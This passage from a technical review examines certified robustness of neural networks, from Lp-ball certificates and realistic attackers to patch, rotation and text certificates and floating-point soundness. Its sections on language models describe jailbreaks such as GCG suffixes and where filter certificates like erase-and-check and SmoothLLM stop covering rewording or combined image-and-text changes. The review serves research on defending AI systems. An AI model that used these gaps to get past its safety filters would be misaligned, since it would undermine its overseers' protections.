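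Assuming people would label all the other altered images correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be about 90%. A certified accuracy of 100% at this radius would therefore not be desirable, because the network would have to keep the original label on images that no longer show the object. However, the study is small, and all three people belonged to the research team. Certified accuracy at 8/255 is still far below this limit, though a few certified balls might contain images that no longer show the object.

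The effect also matters for inputs without certificates. When a complete certifier returns a counterexample, a person may agree with the network's new answer there. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, calls such counterexamples false positives because a domain expert would not count them as errors.

### Boxes and ellipsoids

An Lp ball treats every input value alike, although a network may tolerate large changes to the background and almost none to the object. Some researchers therefore certify regions of other shapes. *Interval Certifications for Multilayered Perceptrons via Lattice Traversal* (Papamichail, Varsos and colleagues, 2026) uses boxes in which each value has its own permitted range. The paper's program repeatedly adjusts the box and uses an existing verifier to check whether the class is still constant inside it. It stops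 when the box cannot grow without losing the guarantee.

There can be many such boxes, each wide in some directions and narrow in others. Papamichail and colleagues prove that finding the best one is intractable in general. If all sides must be equal, the box is an ordinary L-infinity ball, and the number of verifier calls needed to find the best one grows only logarithmically.

They also compute an outer box beyond which the network's answer is certain to change. They call this box a "complete" certification, a use of the word unrelated to a complete certifier. The outer box must contain every input the network puts in the same class, so a single distant input is enough to enlarge it. When the outer box is much larger than the inner one, the inner box gives little idea of how far the class extends.

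Randomized smoothing can produce ellipsoids. If the noise on value i has its own standard deviation σᵢ, dividing each value by its σᵢ makes the noise equal in all directions, and the usual formula applies. The certified region is then every change δ for which

(δ₁/σ₁)² + … + (δd/σd)² ≤ Φ⁻¹(p)²,

where p is again the lower bound on the top class's vote share. With two values, noise levels of 0.25 and 1, and p at 0.9, the region is an ellipse that extends 0.32 in one direction and 1.28 in the other.

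Papers summarize such a region in different ways. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Anisotropic Randomized Smoothing* (2022) reports the radius in the narrowest direction, which is 0.32 in this example. That radius can be compared directly with an ordinary L2 radius, but it doesn't describe the rest of the ellipse. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) distinguishes this radius from the full certified region. *ANCER* (2021) compares regions by volume and bases its claim to the best certified accuracy on that comparison.

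Volume is a poor guide to protection when an input has thousands of values. Lengthening half the axes of a ball in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions by 20% and shortening the other half by 10% multiplies its volume by about 10⁵¹, but an attacker can then leave the region with a smaller change along any of the shortened axes. A larger volume is useful if real changes occur in the longer directions, but the volume alone doesn't show whether they do.

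Reshaping the region can reduce the mismatch between distance and meaning, but boxes cannot remove it. For example, a handwritten 1 might be a single white column on a black background. A box that contains both this image and a copy shifted sideways by one pixel must allow each of the two columns to be white or black independently. The box therefore also contains the all-black image, and a network certified on that box would have to classify this blank image as a 1.

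## Do realistic attacks stay inside the certified ball?

A certificate protects against an attacker who starts with a natural input that someone else chose and moves it by no more than the certified radius. Inside the ball, the attacker may set every value of the input independently. Real attackers can violate both conditions, and some can't set every value independently.

### What an attacker has to preserve

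In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who would attack a real system while keeping to these rules. They sorted attackers by what they are allowed to submit and looked for a plausible example of each kind.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that no person could detect | None found |
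| A given input with any changes that keep its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that has to get past a copyright filter |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition while guards watch |
| Any input with a required content or function | Spam, or malware that must still run |
| Any input at all | A trick that unlocks a stolen phone |

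The usual threat model for certificates is closest to the first row, the only one without an example. The boxing pirate's viewers want the pirate to succeed, and they put up with a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen. Spammers often draw an image from scratch, so there is no original from which to measure a distance. Subtle changes can still help an attacker, since an attack that nobody notices works for longer. But an attacker who fails with a subtle change can try a coarser one or start from a different input.

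In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues describe, the "test set attack", the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the network makes a mistake. Certified training makes this easier because it lowers clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with AD-CERT for an L-infinity radius of 2/255 misclassifies 20.79% of clean images, compared with 8.73% for the same design with ordinary training. An attacker who submits clean images at random would need about five tries on average against the first network and about eleven against the second.

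Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with the others on this point in a separate passage. He thinks the number of mistakes matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right balance depends on how often attackers are present. On CIFAR-10, if every attack within the ball succeeds against the ordinary network and the AD-CERT network keeps its certified accuracy of 65.08%, the AD-CERT network gives more correct answers overall only when attackers alter at least roughly 16% of the inputs. If a successful attack does far more harm than an ordinary mistake, a much smaller share would justify using the AD-CERT network.

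### Which condition each attack breaks

Stickers on road signs put the image outside the certified ball. A sticker that covers 5% of a 224 by 224 colour image, and changes each value there by half the range, has an L2 length of about 43, while the L2 radii in the ImageNet results above go up to 1. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern that an attacker places somewhere in the scene, also puts the image outside the ball, because it changes a few pixels completely and leaves the rest unchanged. Rotated and shifted images are usually outside it too, and Cullen and colleagues warn that traditional norm-based threat models are unlikely to cover them.

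Gilmer and colleagues doubt that anyone who wanted to cause a crash would put stickers on a stop sign. Covering the sign with a bag or knocking it down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every classifier. Wind also blows signs over, so a self-driving car already has to handle missing signs.

Malware authors write the whole file and only need it to run and do its job, so they don't have to stay close to any starting file. They already encrypt the main part of a program and randomise the code that decrypts it. This can change most of the file without changing what the program does, so a certificate for one version covers almost none of the others.

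Phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, can violate a more basic condition, that the true class is constant within the ball. The theorem that turns certified accuracy into a lower bound on accuracy under attack assumes this. A perfect copy of a bank's login page is at distance zero from the genuine page in appearance, so it falls within a ball of any radius, but it is still a phishing page because it is at the wrong web address.

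Fog and blur involve no attacker, but they change the input distribution, so the theorem no longer applies. The changes are also large. A haze that adds 0.1 to every value of a CIFAR-10 image moves it an L2 distance of 5.5, about 39 times the usual certified radius of 36/255. A certifier can still compute a new certificate around the foggy image, but the network may already misclassify that image.

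### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence of adversarial examples outside research. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector for phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the others and found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

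The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients, although they cannot yet prove that any do. Their sample also leaves out the pages a skilled attacker would aim for, which are those the detector classifies as harmless with high confidence. The experts saw only pages on which the detector was uncertain.

A 2021 anti-phishing challenge gives some further support. Participants altered pages to get past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the field.

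A certificate covers every input in the ball, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker used gradients to find one. Attackers without gradients can also search by trial and error. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random variants of a file and keeps the best one at each step, which is similar to a gradient attack. Certificates would be relevant to real attacks if attackers sent inputs close to natural inputs of the right class, but phishing pages mostly aren't close to them.

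The largest body of evidence on this comes from *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which tested detectors on 451,514 real phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023. These detectors compare a page's logo or screenshot with a list of known brands. Even on brands they had learned, six of the detectors missed 39% of the pages on average. The researchers examined 6,000 failures by hand and found that attackers had removed, recoloured or retyped logos. For example, one page showed "FACEBOOK" in capitals and a different font. Some attackers had removed the login form that one type of detector looks for.

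These changes are large compared with certified radii. Shifting every colour value in a 100 by 30 pixel logo by half the range gives an L2 distance of about 47. Ji and colleagues also tested changes too faint to see, but they made those themselves with standard research attacks. Some failures involved no manipulation, because the detector's list lacked newer versions of the logos. When the researchers added them to one detector's list, its detection rate rose from 74% to 88%.

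A phishing page has to fool its human victim, which limits what the phisher can change. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues showed 126 people real phishing pages that a commercial detector had failed to block, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Some pages deceived nearly everyone, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages as phishing. Phishers therefore belong in the third row of the table above, among attackers who may submit anything that looks genuine.

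*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews "real-world" attacks, drawn mainly from MITRE ATLAS, a public list of attacks on AI systems, and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice. It is unclear who would want to carry out such attacks in earnest. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detectors, which watch network traffic for break-ins, but it relies on Apruzzese's work for this rather than a new search.

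The evidence is best for phishing and limited for other targets, such as cameras and speech recognisers. In the cases researchers have been able to examine, attackers made large, visible changes, but nobody has shown that small changes never occur.

### How networks trained for a ball handle other changes

A certificate does not cover changes outside the ball, but training a network to be robust inside the ball could still make it more robust to those changes. Most experiments on this predate 2025 and used networks that newer ones have outperformed, so they show what can happen but not how today's best networks would do.

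In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the strongest defence for MNIST, a network adversarially trained for an L-infinity radius of 0.3 that nobody had broken within that radius. Their attacks could change the image in any way that left the digit readable to a person. One attack changed only background pixels more than two pixels away from a bright stroke, and the network misclassified every digit attacked this way. Another drew a line across the image at a random angle, without any knowledge of the network, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error. Both attacks go far beyond the radius, so they don't contradict any claim made for the defence.

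A year later, *MNIST-C* (2019) introduced a set of 15 corruptions of handwritten digits. Three adversarially trained networks had significantly lower average accuracy on it than a network with ordinary training. Earlier work had found the opposite on CIFAR-10-C, a similar collection of corrupted photographs, where adversarial training improved accuracy.

Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested certified networks on corrupted images in *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*. They used smoothed classifiers whose base networks had been trained on noisy images, and ran the certification procedure around each corrupted test image. The table gives the average certified L2 radius, with wrong answers counted as zero.

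| Corruption | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| Noise, pixelation, JPEG compression | 0.435 | 0.385 |
| Blur and elastic distortion | 0.353 | 0.228 |
| Brightness, contrast, fog, frost, snow | 0.301 | 0.155 |

On CIFAR-10, the average radius fell by 6% under noise and compression but by 35% under weather and lighting changes. On ImageNet, it fell by 36% and 74% respectively. The certificates remain valid for the balls around the corrupted images, but the network makes fewer correct predictions, has smaller certified radii, or both. The average radius cannot separate these effects, which is a known weakness of this measure.

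A plausible cause of this pattern is that a network trained on Gaussian noise learns to handle grain but not gradual changes such as fog. Most of the variation in a photograph is gradual, as in a sky that darkens from top to bottom, and fine detail contributes little. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every scale, so relative to the image it disturbs fine detail most. To test this explanation, Sun, Mehra and colleagues added wave patterns of one frequency at a time to CIFAR-10 images, each with an L2 length of 4. The networks' average radius stayed high under fine waves but was always below 0.3 under broader ones.

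Training networks on images altered at all frequencies raised the average certified radius on ImageNet under weather and lighting changes from 0.155 to 0.242. The radius on clean images also rose, to 0.751, so the radius under those changes was still 68% smaller.

For deterministic certificates, the best evidence comes from Mao and colleagues, who tested certifiably trained networks on MNIST-C in their 2024 benchmark. For each corruption, they measured what share of its clean accuracy each network kept. Certified training helped a lot when the corruption reduced a digit to its outline. Adversarial training did better with added stripes, and both failed when the brightness changed. Mao and colleagues write that brightness was the only exception to the improvement over ordinary training, but they also write that certified training either helps greatly or hurts significantly, depending on the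 corruption. These two descriptions do not quite agree.

They found that the networks with the highest certified accuracy did not reliably perform best on corrupted inputs, so higher certified accuracy is no reason to expect better performance in fog.

Their measure can also make certified networks look better than they are on photographs, where clean accuracy is much lower. For example, a network that gets 54% of clean images right and keeps 95% of that accuracy gets 51% of corrupted images right, while one that gets 91% of clean images right and keeps only 75% of that accuracy gets 68% of corrupted images right.

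The traffic-sign networks described earlier fit this mixed picture: adversarial training improved accuracy on rotated signs but made no difference on rescaled ones.

Robustness in an Lp norm carries over best to corruptions that resemble small independent changes to each pixel, such as noise and compression, and poorly to fog and changes in contrast or scale. On some corruptions, such as brightness in MNIST-C, networks trained to be robust inside the ball perform worse than networks trained normally.

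### The case for the Lp threat model

Mangal and colleagues concede that the Lp threat model looks too weak in one respect and too strong in another. They still argue that certifying robustness under it is worthwhile, and they give several reasons, some better supported by the experiments than others.

They call Lp robustness a minimum requirement for using a network where security matters. This holds for most of the attackers in Gilmer's table. An attacker who may make any change that keeps the content may also make a tiny one, so a network that tiny changes can fool is not safe from that attacker. The experiments don't contradict this, but they show how little the minimum guarantees, since the MNIST network that withstood every known attack within its radius failed after about six random lines.

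The argument also holds only for a small radius. At an L-infinity radius of 0.4 on MNIST, a person can turn most digits into other digits, so certified robustness forces a network to make mistakes. If requiring certified robustness doubles the error rate on ordinary inputs, as it does for the CIFAR-10 networks above, a system whose attackers never use small changes may be better off without that requirement.

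Mangal and colleagues also argue that nobody can formally specify similarity in general, whereas an Lp distance is precise enough to use in proofs. If a certificate relied on a second network trained to judge whether two images look alike, an attacker could fool both networks at once, and the certificate would be unsound. This is a good reason not to base certificates on a learned measure of similarity, but it doesn't show that the Lp ball is the best set anyone can specify.

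*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) tries a narrower set. It keeps an L-infinity limit of 16/255 and adds a second measure meant to exclude "unsafe" changes, which alter what the image shows. The paper then attacks robust ImageNet networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, using only changes that meet both limits. Every network scored higher than under the L-infinity limit alone. Scores should rise whenever an attacker has fewer options, so this is weak evidence for the paper's interpretation that the second measure removes unsafe changes. A more telling result is that one network, XCiT-L12, did better than its place on the leaderboard suggested, so the choice of set can affect which network looks more robust. The paper tested the networks only with attacks and gave no certificates.

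The argument about similarity also leaves out many of the attackers in Gilmer's table. A spammer who draws an image from scratch does not need it to resemble any other image, so even a perfect definition of similarity would not describe what the spammer can do.

Their strongest argument is that other methods build on Lp methods. A rotated image is far from the original in pixel values, but one number, the angle, describes the rotation. Researchers can therefore put a ball around the angle instead of the pixels and adapt the existing proofs. *GSmooth* (2022), for example, extends randomized smoothing to transformations such as blur. This supports continued research on Lp methods, but an ordinary Lp certificate still doesn't guarantee that a network is robust to rotation. That guarantee requires a new certificate computed for rotation.

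Finally, Mangal and colleagues cite work in which Lp robustness brought other benefits, including better performance on unfamiliar inputs. The corruption experiments only partly support this, and the results for smoothed classifiers in fog or snow suggest the opposite.

### Changes that the attacker cannot make

The ball can also include changes that a real attacker could not make. Reaching every point in it requires control over every value that enters the network. A person who puts a sticker on a sign does not control the rest of the scene, the light or the camera.

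In intrusion detection, the input values also depend on one another. Suppose a detector receives the bytes sent, the bytes received and their total for each connection. If a connection sent 2,000 bytes and received 3,000, the total is 5,000. An L-infinity ball around this record includes points where the first two numbers fall and the total rises, which no real traffic can produce. *A No-Defense Defense* argues that such constraints make gradient attacks on intrusion detectors even less practical.

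A certificate covers every point in the ball, so it remains valid against an attacker who can reach only some of them. But an input may fail certification because of a counterexample that no attacker could send, so certified accuracy can understate how well the network resists real attackers. Some certifiers can exclude such counterexamples. In mixed-integer programming, for example, one can add a linear constraint requiring the total to equal the sum of the other two numbers, so that the solver searches only records that satisfy it.

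The usual threat model also assumes that the attacker knows everything about the network. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that combine machine learning with other techniques. A spammer has to get past all four and receives only a delayed, combined result. They argue that a defence that works only against attackers with limited knowledge is still valuable, because such attackers are more common.

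An attacker can have less freedom than the ball allows in one direction and far more in another. For example, an intruder cannot make a record's total differ from the sum of its parts, but can easily send another 10,000 bytes of padding, which moves the record well outside any small ball around the original.

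## Do certificates for patches, rotations and text close the gap?

Researchers have also certified networks against changes that no small Lp ball contains, such as rotations, stickers and added words. The proof must still show that the network's answer is constant over a defined set of inputs, but the set is different, and so is the budget, the number that limits how much the attacker can change the input.

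### Rotations and shifts

For a rotation, the certifier limits the angle instead of the pixels and checks whether the class stays the same for every angle between, say, −10 and 10 degrees. To do this, it has to turn the range of angles into bounds on each pixel value.

Those bounds are hard to get because a rotated grid of pixels doesn't line up with the original one. To fill in a pixel of the rotated image, a program rotates its position back by the same angle and looks up that point in the original. The point usually falls between four pixels, so the program averages their values, giving closer pixels more weight (bilinear interpolation). As the angle grows, the point moves along an arc and passes from one group of four pixels to the next. The pixel's value therefore follows a curve with kinks, while the usual certifiers need straight-line bounds.

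A row of three pixels with values 0, 1 and 0 shows how loose linear bounds can be. If the row shifts by t pixels, with t between −1 and 1, the middle pixel has the value 1 − |t|. Over this range, a straight line that stays below the curve cannot rise above 0, and one that stays above it must be at least 1 at t = 0. The bounds therefore allow every value from 0 to 1 at t = 0, although the true value is 1. Splitting the range at t = 0 makes the bounds exact, because the curve is a straight line on each half.

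*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) describes how an earlier tool, DeepG, finds such lines for real rotations. DeepG computes each pixel's value at a few sampled angles and fits a line to the results, but the line may be wrong between samples. In the example, samples at t = −0.5 and t = 0.5 both give 0.5, which suggests an upper bound of 0.5. The value can change by at most 1 per pixel of shift, and no shift is more than 0.5 from a sample, so raising the line by 0.5 makes it valid. DeepG also cuts the range of angles into slices, and an image counts as certified only if every slice passes.

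Their own tool, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics card can evaluate for all pixels at once. The table covers the first 100 test images of each collection, and both tools certified the same share of them.

| Images and rotation | Slice | Correct without rotation | Certified | Time per image, DeepG | Time per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
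| MNIST, up to 30 degrees | 1 degree | 98% | 98% | 211 s | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, up to 30 degrees | 6 degrees | 98% | 86% | 48 s | 1.14 s |
| CIFAR-10, up to 10 degrees | 1 degree | 74% | 65% | 2,390 s | 7.58 s |

The certified share is much lower on harder images. On TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using a network without geometric training.

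As with Lp balls, the result depends on how well the network suits the certifier. In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) were the first to train networks for deterministic geometric certificates, using a very fast verifier. On a CIFAR-10 network trained for that verifier, the 2022 verifier and Super-DeepG both certify about 63% at 10 degrees. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table, the 2022 verifier never gets above 23%, however finely it divides the range.

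A rotation certificate covers only the images that one formula produces from one stored picture. It is easy to mistake for a guarantee about a tilted camera, which records new pixels and captures parts of the scene that the stored picture lacks. The certificate also doesn't cover an image that someone rotates by 5 degrees and then darkens slightly.

### Patches

An attacker with a sticker can change some pixels completely but cannot change the rest. Levine and Feizi (2020) use this limit in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*. Their classifier classifies each narrow vertical strip of the image separately, with everything else blanked out, and outputs the class predicted for the most strips. A patch can change only the predictions for strips that overlap it.

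Suppose the image is 32 pixels wide and the strips are 4 pixels wide, one starting at each column and wrapping round at the edge. That makes 32 votes. A patch 5 pixels wide overlaps 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips. At worst, all 8 votes switch from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by 16.

| Image | Votes for A, B and C | Lead of A over B | Worst case for A and B | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
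| First | 24, 6 and 2 | 18 | 16 and 14 | Yes |
| Second | 22, 8 and 2 | 14 | 14 and 16 | No |

With so few strips, the classifier can count every vote, so the certificate is exact and lacks the error probability of ordinary randomized smoothing. For a 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi report 57.6% certified accuracy and 83.8% clean accuracy. The best earlier method, based on interval bounds, had 30.3% certified and 47.8% clean accuracy. For a 42 by 42 patch on ImageNet, Levine and Feizi's method had 13.9% certified accuracy. According to *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023), later work with vision transformers raised certified accuracy substantially, and the other main approach hides parts of the image with masks.

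The certificate assumes a single patch of limited width. Two 3 by 3 pixel stickers placed far apart cover 18 pixels, compared with 25 for the 5 by 5 patch. But each sticker overlaps 6 strips, so together they can switch 12 votes. The first image could then end with 12 votes for A and 18 for B.

The size of the patch matters just as much. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) calls the PatchGuard defence brittle because it gives no protection against patches even slightly larger than the size it was built for. *Filtered-ViT* (2025) adds that assumptions about size and placement often fail in medical images, where artefacts can be irregular and spread over several regions.

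### Edits to text and files

Lp norms compare lists of numbers of equal length, so they don't suit text or program files. *RS-Del* (2023) instead uses edit distance, the smallest number of deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. Its classifier takes a vote over copies of the input with random elements deleted, and the certificate guarantees that the result stays the same for up to a certain number of edits.

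For text too, what a radius guarantees depends on how distance is measured. The strings "secure" and "xsecur" are two edits apart, inserting the x and deleting the final e. In Hamming distance, which counts only substitutions, they are six apart because every position differs. *AdaptDel* (2025) notes that RanMASK, one of the methods it compares, certifies only Hamming distance, so its certificates guarantee less at the same radius.

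*RS-Del* argues that the number of edits is a reasonable measure of an attacker's effort when malware authors make small local changes that keep a program working. It is a poor measure when attackers re-encrypt or pad the file, which takes little effort but counts as many edits. In text, a single edit can also change the right answer. Inserting "not" into "the payment is due" reverses its meaning, and a classifier certified for one edit would have to ignore the change.

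Some newer certificates also weaken the guarantee itself to save computation. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* replaces the certificate with a proxy that needs less computation. The method limits how often an attacker can change the answer and still have the proxy accept it, but this limit holds only on average over inputs, so some kinds of input could fail much more often.

### Erase-and-check

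Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. One well-known attack, GCG, automatically searches for a string of apparent gibberish to add to the end of the request. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so certificates for these models usually cover attacks that add or change up to a set number of tokens.

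*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) uses a filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe before they reach the model. The procedure, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to a limit of d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any of these versions harmful.

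If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a harmful prompt, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so the procedure must reject the altered prompt if the filter flags the original. The certified rate is therefore the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts, which can be measured without running an attack. It was 92% on 520 prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter. DistilBERT, a small classifier trained for the task, flagged all 120 test prompts, which came from the same collection as its training prompts.

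The 92% is the same for any d, but raising d adds more versions of each prompt to check, and the filter may wrongly flag a harmless prompt on any of them. With d at 20, the Llama 2 filter still passed 97% of safe prompts. The certified rate means little without the share of safe prompts that pass, because a filter that flagged everything would have a certified rate of 100% and be useless.

Kumar and colleagues extend the method to tokens inserted elsewhere. If the inserted tokens form one continuous block, the procedure removes each possible block in turn. This takes about 0.3 seconds with DistilBERT for blocks of up to 30 tokens. If the attacker can scatter the tokens, the procedure has to remove each possible subset instead. A 30-token prompt has 768,212 versions with up to six tokens removed. In their tests, the check took 28 seconds per prompt with the six-token limit.

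The certificate covers the filter's label and does not show that the model's reply to a prompt that passes is harmless. If the filter misses a harmful request, as the Llama 2 version did 8% of the time, the guarantee doesn't apply to that request. An attacker can also reword the request instead of adding to it. The reworded version is a new prompt, which the filter may miss. Kumar and colleagues leave such changes to future work.

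### The guarantee for SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) instead takes a majority vote over the model's responses. It makes N copies of the prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge, which can be another program, decides whether each response is a jailbreak, and the system returns one of the responses that agree with the majority. In tests, this reduced the success rate of the GCG attack on the language model Vicuna from 98% to below 1%, but that result is not a certificate.

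The guarantee relies on an assumption called k-instability: the attack fails if at least k characters of the added text change, and otherwise succeeds. Let α be the probability that the random changes in one copy defeat the attack. The defence succeeds if at least half of the copies do, which has probability

Σ (N choose t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over t from N/2, rounded up, to N.

Ordinary randomized smoothing measures the votes on an input and then proves how far any attack within the radius can shift them. The SmoothLLM formula instead assumes that random changes will break the attack, so its guarantee doesn't cover a suffix that survives them, however short. Robey and colleagues call this assumption "simplifying".

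Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption that an attack always fails once k of its characters are changed, and found that it rarely holds on two models with seven billion parameters. As they changed more characters, the attacks' success rate fell steeply but levelled off above zero. They therefore allow an attack to succeed with probability up to ε even after k changes. In their example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them added by the attacker, and each copy has 24 characters changed. With k at 6 and ε at 0.05, the probability α that the attack fails on a single copy is at least about 0.93, and according to the formula, a vote over ten copies blocks the attack more than 99.99% of the time.

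That figure is too optimistic if attacks differ in how fragile they are. The 5% comes from a curve fitted to success rates across many attacks, but the formula is valid only if the limit holds for each one. Suppose one suffix in 20 survives every random change and the other 19 survive none. The average is still 5%, but the vote always fails on that one suffix, so the defence stops only 95% of attacks. The revised guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence.

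Two papers from 2026 use stronger words for similar results. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, repair the damaged copies, for example by correcting the spelling, before the model reads them. Their theorem says that the vote leads to a refusal with probability at least 1 − ε if each copy leads to one with probability at least

½ + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N).

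With ten copies and ε at 0.05, each copy must lead to a refusal about 89% of the time. The theorem about voting is correct, but it doesn't show that any particular attack leaves the refusal rate that high.

Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, limit the number of tokens an attacker can change and describe the result as a "deterministic certificate of safety". The main figure in their abstract, a fall in attack success from 84.2% to 1.2%, comes from testing particular attacks and is not a certified rate.

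### How many tokens a certificate can cover

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, avoid the assumption of fragility by applying randomized smoothing to a safety filter. They also consider certifying the model itself. One option is to prove that it won't begin its answer with "sure", the opening many attacks are designed to produce, but an attacker can aim for a different opening. Another is to have a judge assess the whole output, which they expect to be difficult to certify in practice. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* uses a judge in this way for models that take images as input and generate text, and its guarantee holds only if the judge's error rate has a known limit.

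The mathematics explains why certified budgets for text are so small. Suppose the smoothing hides each token with probability β, and the filter flags a share p of the resulting copies. If an attacker replaces d tokens, all d are hidden with probability β^d, and those copies look the same as before. At worst, every other copy loses its flag, so the share that remains is at least

p − (1 − β^d).

With β at 0.5, replacing three tokens can affect 87.5% of the copies, so even a prompt flagged in every copy is guaranteed to keep only 12.5% of its flags. Making the copies by replacing tokens with random ones instead of hiding them gives certificates at least as good. With that method, Chen and colleagues certified a filter based on GPT-4o for 2.02 replaced tokens on average. For changes confined to the end of the prompt, a filter based on Llama 3 reached 6.41, but the automatically generated suffixes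 that Kumar and colleagues describe are 20 tokens long.

### Several kinds of change at once

An attacker can choose a kind of change that has no certificate, or combine two kinds that are certified only separately. Suppose a filter misses a harmful meme only if someone both brightens the picture and adds a word to the caption. Separate certificates for brightening and for the added word would both be true, but the two changes together would get past the filter. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that separate smoothing certificates for text and images cannot simply be combined.

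They derived a joint certificate by adding noise to both the image and the text and calculating the worst combined effect on the vote. They tested it on memes that a safety filter flags as unsafe, even though it passes the picture and the caption separately. With an L2 radius of 0.5 for the image and up to three tokens added to the text, they certified 38% of the examples. With up to five added tokens, they certified almost none. Certifying one example took about 500 seconds on an H100 graphics card, compared with 156 seconds for the image alone.

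The average certified image radius, with one added token, was 3.76. This is not directly comparable with the ImageNet radii of around 1, because the two use different voting rules. An ordinary smoothed classifier needs more than half the votes, whereas this filter labels an input unsafe if more than about one noisy copy in 22,000 is flagged. For an image alone, with σ at 1 and half the copies flagged, the majority rule gives a radius of zero and the lower threshold gives 3.9. A low threshold makes false alarms more likely too, so the radius has to be read together with the filter's accuracy on safe inputs. The average is also inflated because it covers only the 100 of 400 examples that at least one of the compared methods could certify.

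The joint certificate is weakest when the attacker can replace words anywhere in the caption. In that case the average budget was 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text alone, so at least two thirds of the examples had no joint certificate for even one replaced token. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that it is still largely out of reach to certify such a model from end to end, including how it combines text with images, follows instructions and writes its answer.

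## Can rounding error make a certificate false?

Most of the certificates described so far are proofs about the network as a mathematical function computed in exact real arithmetic. The deployed network is a program that rounds almost every intermediate result. Its answer can therefore change inside a ball where the exact function's answer is constant, which makes the certificate false for the program.

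### Floating-point numbers

Computers usually store fractions as floating-point numbers, a binary version of scientific notation. Single precision, a common format for neural networks, uses 32 bits: one for the sign, eight for the power of two, and 23 for the digits after a leading 1. A number therefore has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Double precision has 53 binary digits and half precision has 11.

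The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Between 1 and 2 it is 2⁻²³, about a ten-millionth, but just above 2²⁴ (16,777,216) it is 2. Single precision therefore has no way to store 2²⁴ + 1. That number lies exactly halfway between two that it can store, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 2²⁴. As a result, the order of the same three terms changes the answer:

(2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 0, but (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 1.

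Each layer of a network adds hundreds or thousands of products and rounds as it goes, so the final scores depend slightly on the order of addition. That order can differ between machines. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) analyses this problem using plain sums.

Murray distinguishes two places where rounding can affect a certificate. The first is the network's own execution, where rounding can change which of two nearly tied classes the network predicts. The second is the certifier's computation, where rounding may produce a margin that is too large or a Lipschitz constant that is too small. A certifier that calculates exactly avoids the second problem but not the first.

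### Test images dimmed to the edge of a certificate

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, exploited rounding error in the network's execution. They used MIPVerify, the mixed-integer certifier of Tjeng and colleagues. Because MIPVerify is complete, it certifies an input even when the smallest margin in the ball is barely above zero, where a tiny rounding error can change the class.

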